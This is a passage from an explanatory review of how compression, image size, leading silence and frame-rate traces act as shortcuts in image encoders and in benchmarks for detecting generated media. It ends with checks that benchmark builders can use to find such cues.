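The setup is also extreme, because it builds a separate training set for every test picture and makes compression correlate perfectly with the right or wrong classes. When the researchers gave the training pictures random settings instead, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than with identical settings. The encoder still captured the trace, but similar compression now brought both right and wrong neighbours closer. A test that only recompresses pictures would therefore miss most of the problem, which arises when compression is correlated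 with the label.

Camera traces had a similar effect. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, from the same angle and under the same conditions. Given one photograph of a pair, an encoder had to find the other in a collection. Some encoders were almost always right when the unrelated pictures came from a different type of camera than the search picture. When they came from the same type, accuracy could drop below 85%, because an encoder could rate a picture of something else as more similar than a nearly identical view of the same object. The phones are mostly newer than the cameras, so the experiment doesn't show whether the type of device or its age matters more.

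### Readable information and used information

A trace is readable if a probe can predict it from the encoder's output, and used if changing it changes an answer about the content. A probe measures only whether a trace is readable, and a readable trace may have little effect on any decision.

The 2026 follow-up by Stojnić and colleagues measured both in the same network, which was trained on ImageNet's labels. Five of the six researchers behind the 2025 study wrote it, so it isn't an independent replication. They measured use as the nearest-neighbour accuracy when the trace agreed with the label minus the accuracy when it disagreed. They compared the untreated network with versions using their two remedies, stronger distortions during training and the layer added afterwards to hide the JPEG settings.

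| Remedy | JPEG setting read correctly (%) | Effect of JPEG on naming objects (points) | Objects named correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 2.7 | 78.2 |
| Distortions during training | 30.7 | 1.4 | 77.3 |
| Layer added afterwards | 31.2 | 0.8 | 77.2 |
| Both | 24.7 | 0.3 | 76.5 |

Chance accuracy for reading the JPEG setting is 16.7%. With both remedies, the probe keeps about 40% of its original advantage over chance, but the setting's effect on naming objects falls by almost 90%. Judging by the probe alone would therefore underestimate how well the remedies worked. The second and third rows also rank differently on the two measures, because the added layer leaves the setting slightly more readable than the distortions do but reduces its effect more.

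The remedies lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 1.7 points, but they also weakened traces they did not target. The added layer learned only from JPEG settings, yet it reduced a probe's accuracy at identifying the camera's make from 23.8% to 19.4%, against a chance level of 11.1%.

Probes at different depths show where a network keeps or discards a trace. Stojnić and colleagues divided the network into five blocks and found that the JPEG setting was easy to read after the second block. In a network trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures, the setting became harder to read after the third block. In one trained on pictures whose compression was strongly linked to their class, it continued to become easier to read through the last block.

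### Where the dependence comes from

Stojnić and colleagues made those linked pictures for an experiment on the cause. They assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class, then recompressed a chosen share of the pictures with their class's setting and the rest with random settings. As the share grew, the traces became easier to read and affected object naming more. Resizing and the camera's make also became easier to read, although only JPEG settings had been linked to the classes.

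When compression was strongly linked to class in the training pictures, the network did worse on ordinary test pictures. But its accuracy rose when the test pictures had the same link. A test set held out from the linked collection would therefore have made this network look better than one trained without the link.

Real datasets have such links too, though the one between JPEG settings and classes is weak. The researchers measured it with Cramér's V, which is 0 for unrelated categories and 1 when one category determines the other. The value was 0.047 for the standard edition of ImageNet and 0.067 for the larger one. Encoders trained on the larger edition were consistently more sensitive to the traces, but the stronger link may not be the reason, because that edition also contains many more pictures and the training recipes differ slightly.

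The link is stronger for camera settings in LAION, a collection of web pictures with captions. Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions of about 40 million pictures with Exif data into 6,238 topics. Football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and birds and kitchens differed in exposure time. They then selected three sets of 6.4 million pictures with weak, natural and strong links (0.166, 0.255 and 0.396) and trained CLIP-style encoders on each. With stronger links, the type of camera interfered more with finding matching photographs, and the encoders were worse at recognising objects. The probe results showed no clear trend, which is another reason not to judge the harm by them alone.

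These experiments show that links in the training data can make an encoder depend on traces, but not that every readable trace comes from such a link. In another test, Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on pictures made by the image generator Stable Diffusion and compressed all of them in the same way, which removed any link between compression and class. A probe still identified the JPEG setting 29.9% of the time and the amount of resizing 61.6% of the time, about as often as after training on photographs. They suggest that the generator reproduces traces from its own training photographs. A simpler possibility is that training on images with the same compression does not teach a network to ignore differences in compression.

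Reducing an encoder's dependence on these traces seems to help it with unfamiliar pictures. Training on distorted pictures to reduce the dependence raised a label-trained network's accuracy from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other renditions of objects, and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. Training on grey and recoloured pictures probably helps with sketches anyway, so only part of the gain may come from removing the traces. The added layer helped most with the encoders that were most sensitive to traces, and sometimes made less sensitive ones such as DINOv2 slightly worse.

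### An encoder trained on camera data

Zheng, Shrivastava and Owens (2023), in *EXIF as Language*, trained an encoder to recognise camera traces on purpose. They used the CLIP loss but replaced each caption with the photograph's Exif data written as text, such as "Focal Length: 35.0 mm". The training data came from 1.5 million photographs and covered 44 kinds of Exif entry. They gave the encoder patches 124 pixels wide at full resolution, because shrinking the photographs could have removed the fine detail it was meant to learn.

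Probes showed that the encoder had also learned properties that the Exif data doesn't list. On two collections with artificial lens distortion, a probe picked the right distortion strength from 20 options in 31% and 35% of cases, compared with 21% and 22% for CLIP and 5% by chance. Probing also separated doctored photographs from real ones in 85% of cases on one collection, when the pictures were cropped instead of resized. CLIP reached 82% there, and an encoder trained on ImageNet's labels reached only 64%.

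The 2025 study contradicts the claim by Zheng and colleagues that training with captions typically produces encoders that discard camera properties. The gap of only 3 points between their encoder and CLIP had already cast some doubt on it. CLIP's low score on lens distortion suggests that caption training keeps some traces much better than others.

The main use of their encoder is to find spliced photographs, in which somebody has pasted part of one photograph into another:

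1. A program cuts overlapping patches from the whole picture, and the encoder turns each into a list of numbers.
2. The program multiplies the lists of every pair of patches, entry by entry, and adds up the products. A high total means that the two patches appear to come from the same camera with the same settings.
3. It combines the totals for all pairs into one score. A low score suggests a splice.
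4. To locate the splice, it sorts the patches into groups with similar patterns of totals, and treats the smaller region as the pasted part.

Suppose that 20 of 100 patches come from a second photograph, and the total is 0.9 for two patches from the same photograph and 0.3 for two from different ones. Two patches picked at random, with repeats allowed, come from different photographs 32% of the time. The average total is then 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.32 × 0.3, or about 0.71, compared with 0.9 for an untouched picture.

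The method does not need the suspect picture's Exif data or doctored examples for training. It relies on differences between the camera traces of the two source photographs, so a splice of two pictures taken with the same phone and similar settings would be much harder to find.

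## Detectors of generated media that rely on file format, image size or silence

Stojnić and colleagues added a link between compression and class to ImageNet to study its effect. Datasets for detecting generated media often have such a link already, and it can be almost perfect. The real examples come from cameras and websites, while the fakes come from a generator and the researchers' own software, so the two classes usually differ in file format, size or length. A detector can learn these differences instead of the traces that generation leaves.

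### The two kinds of file in GenImage

In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined GenImage, a large benchmark for detectors of generated images. Its real pictures are photographs from ImageNet, and its generated pictures show the same classes of object. The generated pictures come from eight generators, including Midjourney and two versions of Stable Diffusion. Each generator has its own subset, with about as many photographs as generated pictures. Researchers usually train a detector on one subset and test it on all eight, to see whether it recognises pictures from generators it was not trained on.

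The photographs and the generated pictures match in content but differ in file format and size. The photographs are JPEG files, mostly saved at a quality of 96 out of 100, while the generated pictures are PNG files, which are compressed without loss. Each generator makes square pictures of one fixed size: 128 pixels wide for BigGAN, 256 for three other generators, 512 for Wukong and both versions of Stable Diffusion, and 1,024 for Midjourney. The photographs come in many sizes, but most are around 450 pixels on each side.

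GenImage is not unusual. Grommelt and colleagues list six datasets of this kind, all of which combine photographs that were mostly JPEGs with generated PNGs. In one dataset, the photographs had been converted to PNG, but conversion does not remove the errors that JPEG compression introduced.

The baseline detector for GenImage is ResNet50, a standard convolutional network that scales every picture to 224 by 224 pixels. A photograph 450 pixels wide shrinks to about half its width, a 256-pixel picture shrinks only slightly, and a 128-pixel picture is enlarged. Resizing leaves faint traces that vary with the amount of scaling, so the network can still detect differences in original size.

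### How the detectors used compression and size

Grommelt and colleagues first trained detectors on the original GenImage files and tested them on JPEG-compressed copies. At a quality of 95, where people would hardly notice the compression, accuracy averaged over all combinations of training and test subsets was 53.9%. At a quality of 80 it was 50.6%, practically the same as guessing. Nearly all the errors were generated pictures that the detectors classified as real.

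Compression might have caused this by destroying the traces that generators leave. To rule that out, the researchers ran a second test with only real photographs. They took PNG portraits from FFHQ, compressed them to different degrees, and measured how often a detector trained on the Midjourney subset correctly classified them as real.

| Format of the portraits | Classified as real (%) |
|---|---|
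| PNG | 80.5 |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.8 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.9 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 99.95 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100 |

Light compression alone reduced the share of these portraits that the detector misclassified as generated from almost 20% to about 5%. The detector had learned to associate JPEG traces with real photographs, since the portraits contain no generator traces that compression could have removed. Image size can't explain the drop, because the portraits are 1,024 pixels wide in every row. But it may have contributed to the errors in the first row, since Midjourney's pictures are also 1,024 pixels wide.

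To test whether detectors relied on image size, Grommelt and colleagues grouped ImageNet's photographs by their dimensions and measured accuracy in each group. They used detectors trained on pictures with matching compression, because the original detectors classified nearly every JPEG photograph as real, whatever its size. The detector trained on BigGAN's 128-pixel pictures classified most photographs correctly but made more mistakes on those with a side of 100 to 150 pixels. The one trained on Midjourney's pictures was less accurate on large photographs. The Stable Diffusion detector showed no clear trend, because most photographs are about as large as Stable Diffusion's pictures, so size does little to distinguish them.

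The groups contain different photographs, so the small photographs might be harder to classify for some other reason, such as poor quality. Resizing the same photographs would have avoided this problem. But the difficult sizes change with the generator, from small for BigGAN to large for Midjourney, which is hard to explain unless the detectors use size.

### Training on matched pictures

The researchers then removed both differences from the training data:

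1. They kept only photographs with a JPEG quality of 96 and compressed the generated pictures to the same quality.
2. They used only the three generators that make 512-pixel pictures, and only photographs between 450 and 550 pixels on each side.
3. They used equal numbers of photographs and generated pictures for each ImageNet class.
4. They cropped every picture to its central 450 pixels before shrinking it to 224, so that all pictures went through the same resizing.

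This reduced the training set from about 320,000 pictures to 75,000. Average accuracy across the benchmark's test sets still rose, from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin-T, a network with a different design.

These averages seem to include the generator used for training, on which the original detectors were nearly perfect, so the gain on unfamiliar generators is larger than 11 points. Accuracy fell slightly on the three generators with 512-pixel images, so the whole improvement came from the other five. If the average covers all eight, ResNet50 gained at least 8 × 11.06 / 5, or almost 18 points, on average on those five. The largest gain for one pair of training and test generators was 41 points.

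Matching the compression alone improved accuracy on unfamiliar generators only slightly, so most of the 11-point gain came from matching the sizes, the new cropping or balancing the classes, which the researchers changed together. Matching the compression did make the detectors more robust to compression. When the researchers compressed the test pictures to a quality of 95, these detectors averaged 67.2% accuracy, compared with 53.9% for the original detectors.

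### Why accuracy can rise on new sources and fall on old ones

A detector trained on Stable Diffusion can learn that pictures 512 pixels wide are usually generated. The rule also works for Wukong, whose pictures are the same size, so the original test made the detector look as if it could recognise an unfamiliar generator. For a generator that makes 256-pixel pictures, the rule is unhelpful or wrong. After Grommelt and colleagues removed the size difference from the training data, accuracy on Wukong dropped by about 7 points because the detector could no longer use the rule. It did much better on pictures of other sizes because it had learned cues other than size.

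The compression result is more puzzling, because all eight subsets combine JPEG photographs with generated PNG pictures. A detector that relied on this difference should have done well on every generator, and removing the difference should have lowered accuracy. Grommelt and colleagues expected that drop and were surprised when accuracy rose slightly. They suggest that matched training makes a detector learn traces of generation, which survive resizing better than JPEG traces do, and that the original detectors did not simply separate compressed pictures from uncompressed ones. If generators imitate the JPEG traces in their training photographs, as Stojnić and colleagues also suspected, the detectors may have learned to tell genuine traces from one generator's imitation of them, which would not help much with a generator that imitates them differently.

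They did not test either explanation. Both are consistent with the FFHQ result, where the detector still classified most uncompressed portraits as real. If it had used only the presence of compression, it should have classified far more of them as fake.

Compressing GenImage's generated pictures to match the photographs has since become common. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compresses them all at quality 96 and describes this as established practice. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024), which presents a detector called B-Free, goes further. In addition to a matched selection of 5,000 real and 5,000 generated GenImage pictures, it uses a test collection that stores both classes without compression.

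Other collections have the same problem. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a set of faces in which all the photographs checked share one JPEG quantization table and all the generated pictures share another. A program can separate the classes by reading the start of each file, without looking at the pixels. The detectors tested on that set did much worse on a second collection made of screenshots. Taking a screenshot rescales and recompresses every picture in the same way, so the detectors may have failed because the compression cue was gone, or because the new pictures differed in other ways.

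### Silence at the beginning of fake clips

Sound gives detectors of fake video more cues to how a file was prepared. Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues (2024), in *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning*, found one such cue in FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M, two of the most widely used datasets of deepfakes (videos in which a person's face or voice is faked). The fake clips start with 25 to 30 milliseconds of silence, less than the length of one frame at 30 frames per second.

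This silence alone was enough to separate real from fake clips with an AUC (area under the curve) of more than 98%. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake clip receives a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 50%, and ranking every fake above every real clip gives 100%.

*DeepFake Doctor* (2025) checked FakeAVCeleb separately, counting any quiet opening of at least 20 milliseconds as silence. The silence appeared in every type of manipulation that included fake sound. A single speech synthesiser produced all the fake sound in the dataset, so the silence probably came from the synthesiser or from the program that added its output to the video.

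Trimming the silence from the test clips shows how much a detector depends on it. Smeu and colleagues' own detector, AVH-Align, compares the sound with the picture. They trained one version on real and fake clips, and another only on real clips from VoxCeleb2, a collection of people speaking. *Generalizing Video DeepFake Detection by Self-generated Audio-Visual Pseudo-Fakes* (2026) brings the results together:

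| Training clips | Silence in test clips | AUC on FakeAVCeleb (%) | AUC on AV-Deepfake1M (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and fake, same dataset | Kept | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| Real and fake, same dataset | Trimmed | 99.2 | 83.1 |
| Real and fake, the other dataset | Trimmed | 70.8 | 63.6 |
| Real only, VoxCeleb2 | Trimmed | 94.6 | 83.5 |

On AV-Deepfake1M, trimming less than a thirtieth of a second of sound lowered the detector's AUC from 100% to 83.1%. On FakeAVCeleb, the trimming made no difference, so the detector could recognise those fakes in some other way. That way may not be much more reliable, since the detector scored only 63.6% when trained on FakeAVCeleb and tested on AV-Deepfake1M.

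Training on real clips alone avoids the problem because the program gets no fakes, so it cannot learn how their preparation differs from that of real clips. It learns how speech and lip movements normally go together, and gives a clip a high score if they don't match. Compared with training on a dataset's own fakes, this worked as well on trimmed clips from AV-Deepfake1M and was 4.6 points worse on FakeAVCeleb. On both datasets it beat training on the other dataset's fakes by about 20 points or more.

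The method also misses fakes whose lips match the sound well, whatever other traces they contain. On TalkingHeadBench, another collection, AVH-Align scored 28.5 and 44.9, apparently its AUC and average precision. An AUC that far below 50% means it generally rated real clips as more suspicious than fakes. Perhaps newer generators, which animate a face directly from the sound, match the lips to the sound more closely than ordinary recordings do.

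Besides the silence, file size may also reflect a difference in how the real and fake videos in these datasets were prepared. In *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data*, Astrid and Foteinopoulou (2026) divided each file's size by the length of the video. This number alone gave an AUC of 91.5% on the test clips of a challenge based on AV-Deepfake1M and 85.8% on FakeAVCeleb. On a third dataset, DFDC, it was no better than guessing. The cause is unknown, and the researchers did not test whether a detector that uses decoded frames and sound can detect the same difference.

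A simple classifier trained on file size and length in FakeAVCeleb had an AUC of 86.5% on the challenge clips, so testing a FakeAVCeleb detector on those clips would not expose reliance on this cue.

### Speech recordings with the opposite cue

*Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) had already identified silence as an artificial cue in ASVspoof 2019, the standard dataset for detecting synthetic speech at the time. In this dataset, the real recordings had the longer silences. Developers usually trim silence from the recordings they use to train speech synthesisers, so the synthetic speech starts and ends abruptly.

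Müller and colleagues trained a small network to detect fake recordings using only the length of the silence at the start of each recording. Its equal error rate was 15.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector accepts equals the share of real recordings it rejects.

Full detectors used the silence too. One network, trained on untrimmed recordings, had an error rate of 7.4% on untrimmed test recordings and 35.3% on trimmed ones. Trimming the training recordings rather than the test recordings raised the error rate of RawNet2, an established detector, from 3.6% to 15.5%. Three other networks had error rates between 5.9% and 8.3% on complete recordings and between 19% and 25% on random 2.4-second sections, which often left out the beginning. Short sections also contain less speech, but trimming the silence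 from complete recordings had at least as large an effect.

The organisers of the 2021 challenge included hidden test sets without the silent parts. According to *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026), the top-ranked systems did worse on them, especially on speech generated from text.

Silence indicated real speech in ASVspoof but fake clips in Smeu and colleagues' datasets, so a detector that learned the rule from one would mislabel data from the other.

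### Frame types and frame rate in generated video

The best-documented case for fully generated videos is in *Where the Real Clips Came From*, in which Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined four benchmarks of real and generated video. They first trained a simple classifier only on how many frames were stored complete and how many were predicted from one or both directions. A program can read a frame's type without decoding the picture.

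| Benchmark | Original files (AUC, %) | Re-encoded, equal length (AUC, %) |
|---|---|---|
| GenVidBench | 99.9 | 48.1 |
| AIGVDBench | 99.7 | 63.3 |
| GenVideo, with added real clips | 83.9 | 61.3 |
| DVF | 89.3 | 62.5 |

The classifier did so well mainly because real clips were longer. In GenVidBench, real clips typically have 250 frames and generated ones 16. The two classes also came from encoders with different settings, and using the same codec for both does not remove that difference. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) converted all videos in AIGVDBench to H.264 to prevent a format cue. But when Cakiroglu and colleagues compared sections of equal length, the real clips still had mostly frames predicted from one direction, and the generated clips had mostly frames predicted from both. The classifier's AUC was 94.5%.

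Re-encoding all clips with the same settings weakened the cue but did not remove it, because the H.264 software assigns frame types based on a clip's content. Only a fixed sequence of frame types, combined with a minimum clip length of two seconds, reduced the AUC to exactly 50% on all four benchmarks.

These results show that real and generated clips differ as files. Most detectors take in decoded frames and can't read the frame types directly, so they might not be affected. But the frame rate did affect ReStraV, a detector that measures how straight a path an image encoder's output follows from frame to frame. ReStraV takes 24 frames from two seconds of video. At 30 frames per second they are all different, but at 8 frames per second two seconds of video contain only 16 frames, so at least 8 of the 24 are repeats. Most generators in GenVidBench produce 8 to 10 frames per second, while the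 real clips have 30, so the repeats occurred only in generated clips. Cakiroglu and colleagues credit Michels and colleagues (2026) with finding this problem.

When Cakiroglu and colleagues re-encoded every clip at 8 frames per second, all clips contained repeated frames, and ReStraV's AUC fell from 85.2% to 60.1%. The same measurements separated GenVidBench's two collections of real clips from each other almost as well, at 58.7%. The lower frame rate also discards real information about movement, which could explain part of the drop. Detection was still possible, though, as WaveRep, which uses fine traces in the pixels, scored 97.1%.

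A test with only real clips gives clearer evidence. The researchers trained a classifier on ReStraV's measurements for AIGVDBench and set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the real clips as generated. Re-encoding these clips at their original frame rate left the share at 5%, but also reducing them to 8 frames per second raised it to 72%.

The effect also appears with files that researchers use. GenVideo distributes real clips from the MSR-VTT collection at 3 frames per second, although the originals have 25 to 30, and the same classifier flagged 90% of these 3-frame clips as generated. Other researchers noticed the low frame rate and used the original collection instead, as *Training-free Detection of Generated Videos via Spatial-Temporal Likelihoods* (2026) reports.

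Setting a new threshold using real clips from the new collection brings the false alarm rate back to about 5%, but it doesn't make the detector better at telling generated clips from real ones. When Cakiroglu and colleagues did this, the share of generated clips caught fell from 39% to 22% for ReStraV, but only from 95% to 93% for WaveRep.

### When compression history is legitimate evidence

If generators save PNG files and cameras save JPEGs, a picture's format is evidence of where it came from. Forensic examiners use compression history, so removing it from a benchmark may seem wrong.

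How strongly a file's format suggests that a picture is generated depends on the pictures a detector is used on. Suppose 5% of the photographs and 60% of the generated pictures among some email attachments are PNG files, which makes PNGs 12 times as common among the generated pictures. If one picture in a hundred is generated, 10,000 attachments contain 60 generated PNGs and 495 photographic ones, so only about 11% of the PNGs are generated. On a website that converts every upload to JPEG, the final format is no evidence either way. In GenImage, the format always shows whether a picture is generated, because of how the benchmark's makers saved the files. A detector that learns this will be far too confident elsewhere. *BIAS-ID* (2026) concludes that in realistic use, such a detector's verdict depends mainly on the compression level, not on whether the picture is real.

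Compression history is better evidence when the manipulation itself caused the trace. An area pasted from one JPEG into another may have a different compression history from its surroundings. An examiner can compare the two areas within the same file, so the result can't come from a general difference between collections of real and fake pictures. An examiner can also use signs of a second compression directly to judge whether a video is the camera's original file, but these signs don't show that the events in the video are fake, since ordinary uploading produces them too.

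Müller and colleagues make a similar distinction for silence. They consider its content legitimate evidence, but not its length, because anyone can trim a recording. Real recorded silence contains faint background noise and traces of the microphone, which a speech synthesiser is unlikely to imitate perfectly. *The Sound of Silence* (2022) supports this, attributing most of its detector's accuracy to the difficulty of synthesising silence with realistic statistics.

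Some detectors use compressed data on purpose. *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026) describes one that reads a video's compressed stream and mainly uses statistics about movement. Generated clips may move more or less than real ones, so the researchers also tested the detector on real and generated clips with equal amounts of movement. For the generator CogVideo, the AUC was 90% before this matching and 91% after, so the amount of movement did not explain the result.

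Matching clips on movement does not rule out a difference in how they were prepared, however. When Cakiroglu and colleagues matched clips on the amount of movement, no detector's score changed by more than 1.6 points, even though the frame rate was helping ReStraV. They found that the movement data stored by the codec can also separate collections of real video from each other, with an AUC between 51% and 98% depending on the pair. A detector that reads the compressed stream therefore also needs to be tested on real videos from other sources, encoded in other ways.

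## Checks for artificial cues when a benchmark is built

In most of these cases, researchers found the cue only after a network had used it. People who build a benchmark can look for cues before they release it, and most of the checks need only the data and an ordinary network. They should run several, because each check misses cues that another would find.

### Training on the trace alone

Benchmark builders can train a small classifier only on a part of each file that should be unrelated to the answer, such as the borders of a picture or the first fraction of a second of sound, or on a single number, such as the file's size. They can then compare its accuracy on held-out files with chance. Researchers tested the silence at the start of fake clips this way.

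If a classifier given only a part of the data that holds no content beats chance, a trace in that part predicts the label in this collection. The part must really be free of content, which a strip along the top of a photograph often isn't, because it shows sky. The result doesn't prove that a larger network uses the trace, or even that it could, since a detector that takes in decoded frames, for example, can't read the file size.

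If the classifier stays at chance, the result rules out very little, because the cue may be in another part of the file or may work only in combination with something else.

Benchmarks that ask questions about videos allow a similar check without any training. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) recommends testing models with only the question text, with a single frame, or with shuffled frames. *Video-Index* (2026) applies such shortcut tests to 115 benchmarks, using up to 300 questions from each. With 300 questions, chance alone shifts a score by about 3 points, so an audit of this size detects only large shortcuts.

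Some of the shortcuts have large effects. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* tested models on questions about traffic accidents, and on one benchmark their accuracy consistently rose when they received no video. Lim et al. (2026) found that scores tend to be higher on benchmarks with more questions that models can answer without the video. These shortcuts are mostly in the wording of the questions, so a benchmark that passes a no-video test may still contain cues from compression or camera movement.

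### Altering the trace without retraining

Benchmark builders can change the trace in copies of the test files and compare a trained network's accuracy on the copies with its accuracy on the originals. Three changes are useful: deleting the trace, exaggerating it, and replacing it with the version that usually goes with another answer.

In the toy example from the first section, the network had an accuracy of 82%, with a trace in 40% of the clips and 70% accuracy on the rest. Deleting the trace from the test clips lowers this to 70% if the network can judge those clips by content, or to 62% if it can only guess. Replacing the trace with one that points to the opposite answer lowers it to 42%, so replacement is the more sensitive test.

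A drop in accuracy suggests that this network uses the trace, but accuracy may also drop simply because the altered files are unlike those it was trained on. One can check for this by making an equally large change that leaves the trace alone, such as blacking out a strip inside the picture instead of the border. The problem does not arise when exaggerating the trace raises accuracy, as it did with colour fringes.

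If accuracy doesn't change, the network may still get the same information from somewhere else. Another network, or the same one after longer training, may also use a trace that this one ignored.

### Removing the trace and retraining

One check is to remove the trace from both the training and test files, train a new network from scratch, and compare it with one trained on the originals. This measures how well a network can do without the trace, which is usually what a benchmark's builders want to know. It doesn't measure how much the trace contributed to the original network's performance, though the result is easy to misread that way.

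Suppose that a second trace marks the same 40% of clips in the toy example. The editing software might leave both a faint logo and a particular flicker, for instance. A network needs only one of them:

| Traces left in the clips | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Logo and flicker | 82 |
| Flicker only | 82 |
| Logo only | 82 |
| Neither | 70 |

Someone who removes only the logo, retrains and still measures 82% accuracy will conclude that the logo was harmless. Testing the flicker separately will lead to the same conclusion about the flicker. Removing both lowers accuracy to 70%. If the flicker marked only half of the clips with a logo, removing the logo would lower accuracy to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76%, so the logo would seem to add 6 points to accuracy instead of 12.

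Training on each trace alone would have exposed both. A classifier that received only the logo would be right on the 40% of clips that have one and on half of the rest, for a total of 70%, well above chance. Researchers can also remove every suspected trace and then put them back one at a time. In the toy example, putting back either trace raises accuracy from 70% to 82%. Noroozi and Favaro's jigsaw experiment worked this way, since leaving out one precaution lets one cue back in. With five suspected traces, this method takes seven rounds of training (the originals, the cleaned files and one for each trace), whereas testing every combination would take 32.

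The drop in accuracy can also overstate how much a network relied on the cue, because cropping off a border may remove scene content the network was using. If the cleaning treats the classes differently, it may introduce a new cue.

### Changing the label before and after processing

This check is for tasks in which a program creates the label by changing the material, for example by mirroring a picture or reversing a video:

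1. Start from material that hasn't gone through the processing step in question.
2. Make the labelled change first and then process the result.
3. Process another copy first and then make the same change.
4. Subtract one result from the other, pixel by pixel.

If the difference is zero for every file, the order-swap argument for mirrored photographs applies, so the step adds no cue to a balanced collection. Otherwise the step may add a cue, and the builders have to train a network to find out whether the cue is usable, as Wei and colleagues did in their H.264 test.

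The check covers only processing that the builders can repeat, such as H.264 compression, and not what an uploader's phone did to the file before the upload. Steps that pass separately may also fail in combination, as JPEG compression and demosaicing do for mirroring, so the builders should run the material through the whole chain.

### Data in which there is nothing to find

Benchmark builders can check for artificial cues by making a set of files whose content can't reveal the answer, sending them through every step of the real pipeline, and training a network on them. The network should score no better than chance on held-out files. The billiards game without friction and the mirrored noise pictures were controls of this kind.

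Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, ran such a control for a different task. They drew three sets of photographs at random from one collection and trained a network to tell which set a photograph belonged to. With up to 1,000 photographs in each set, the network memorised them and reached 100% accuracy on its training data. On new photographs it scored about 33%, which is chance for three sets.

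A score clearly above chance shows that some step in building the benchmark left a cue to the answer. With 10,000 test files and two equally common answers, luck typically moves the score by only half a percentage point, so 52% would already be suspicious. With 100 files, luck typically moves it by five points, so 55% would not be evidence of a cue.

A score at chance rules out cues only from the steps that the files went through. Liu and He's three sets had the same origin and processing, so their control could reveal a mistake in the split or the training program but not a difference between cameras or websites. A cue that needs sharp edges or a moving camera also won't appear in noise.

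### Testing on another source

Benchmark builders can check for artificial cues by training a model on one collection and testing it on another that shows the same things, then doing the reverse. Torralba and Efros did this with six collections of photographs in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011). For finding pictures that contain a car, average precision was 53.4 when the training and test pictures came from the same collection and 27.5 when they came from different ones.

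Such comparisons are fairer between different classifiers on the same test pictures than between one classifier's scores on different test sets, because some collections are easier than others. A car classifier trained on PASCAL scored 35.2 on PASCAL and averaged 32.6 elsewhere. That small drop is misleading because most of the other test sets were easier. On PASCAL's own pictures, classifiers trained on the other collections averaged only 22.7.

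A drop in performance on the new source means that something the network learned doesn't carry over, but that may not be an artificial cue. Torralba and Efros suggest several causes, including the choice of subjects, photographers' habits and differences in how people label the pictures. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) includes the camera among the causes. If performance doesn't drop, the two sources may share the cue.

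### Naming the dataset

Torralba and Efros also set a task called "Name That Dataset", in which they trained a simple classifier to identify which of 12 datasets a picture came from, using 1,000 training pictures from each. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. With cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, it reached 61%, compared with 20% by chance. Some of that accuracy came from the content of the pictures, because Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side and ImageNet had many racing cars.

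When a benchmark takes each class from a different source, as fake-image benchmarks often do, a network that can identify an image's source can also identify its class.

Liu and He repeated the experiment with three much larger and more varied collections: YFCC, which contains Flickr photographs, and CC and DataComp, which contain captioned web pictures. A network trained on a million pictures from each named the right collection for 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% by chance. A network with only 7,000 weights still reached 72.4%. Twenty researchers, who could look through the training pictures for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

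To test whether faint traces explained this, Liu and He altered all the pictures and retrained the network. Random colour changes, noise, blurring and shrinking to 64 by 64 pixels each left accuracy between 75% and 81%. They concluded that such traces were not the main reason. But they applied only one treatment at a time, and a network that can no longer use compression traces can still use picture size.

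Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, approached the question from the other side. They replaced the pictures with versions that keep only one kind of information, and trained a new classifier on each version:

| What the classifier received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original pictures | 82.0 |
| Pictures compressed and rebuilt by a network | 77.4 |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2 |
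| Maps showing the type of object at each pixel | 69.8 |
| Long written descriptions | 66.1 |
| Short written descriptions | 63.8 |
| The same pixels in random order | 52.2 |
| Average colour only | 48.5 |

The descriptions are good evidence that content matters, because text contains no pixels. The program that wrote them may have described some pictures as blurry, but that would hardly explain 66%. The rebuilt pictures are weaker evidence. Zeng and colleagues take the small drop to 77.4% as a sign that low-level traces matter less than content, but an enlarged small picture will probably still look soft after a network has rebuilt it.

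Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that picture size is the main cue. The three collections have different typical sizes, and scaling every picture to 224 by 224 pixels leaves traces of the original size. Their own three networks named the collection correctly for 84% to 87% of pictures, and they then ran several tests:

- They gave the trained networks 1,000 artificial textures that were 100 pixels wide, a common size in DataComp, and 1,000 that were 640 pixels wide, which is more typical of CC. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of the small textures to DataComp, and 49% to 57% of the large ones to CC.
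- They shrank every picture to 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224. Accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%.
- They shrank each picture to 224 pixels, enlarged it again and kept only the difference from the original. Networks trained on these differences scored 88% to 89%.
- They enlarged DataComp's pictures with a program that adds plausible detail, and trained a network to separate the enlarged copies from the originals. It was right 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, although both showed the same scenes.

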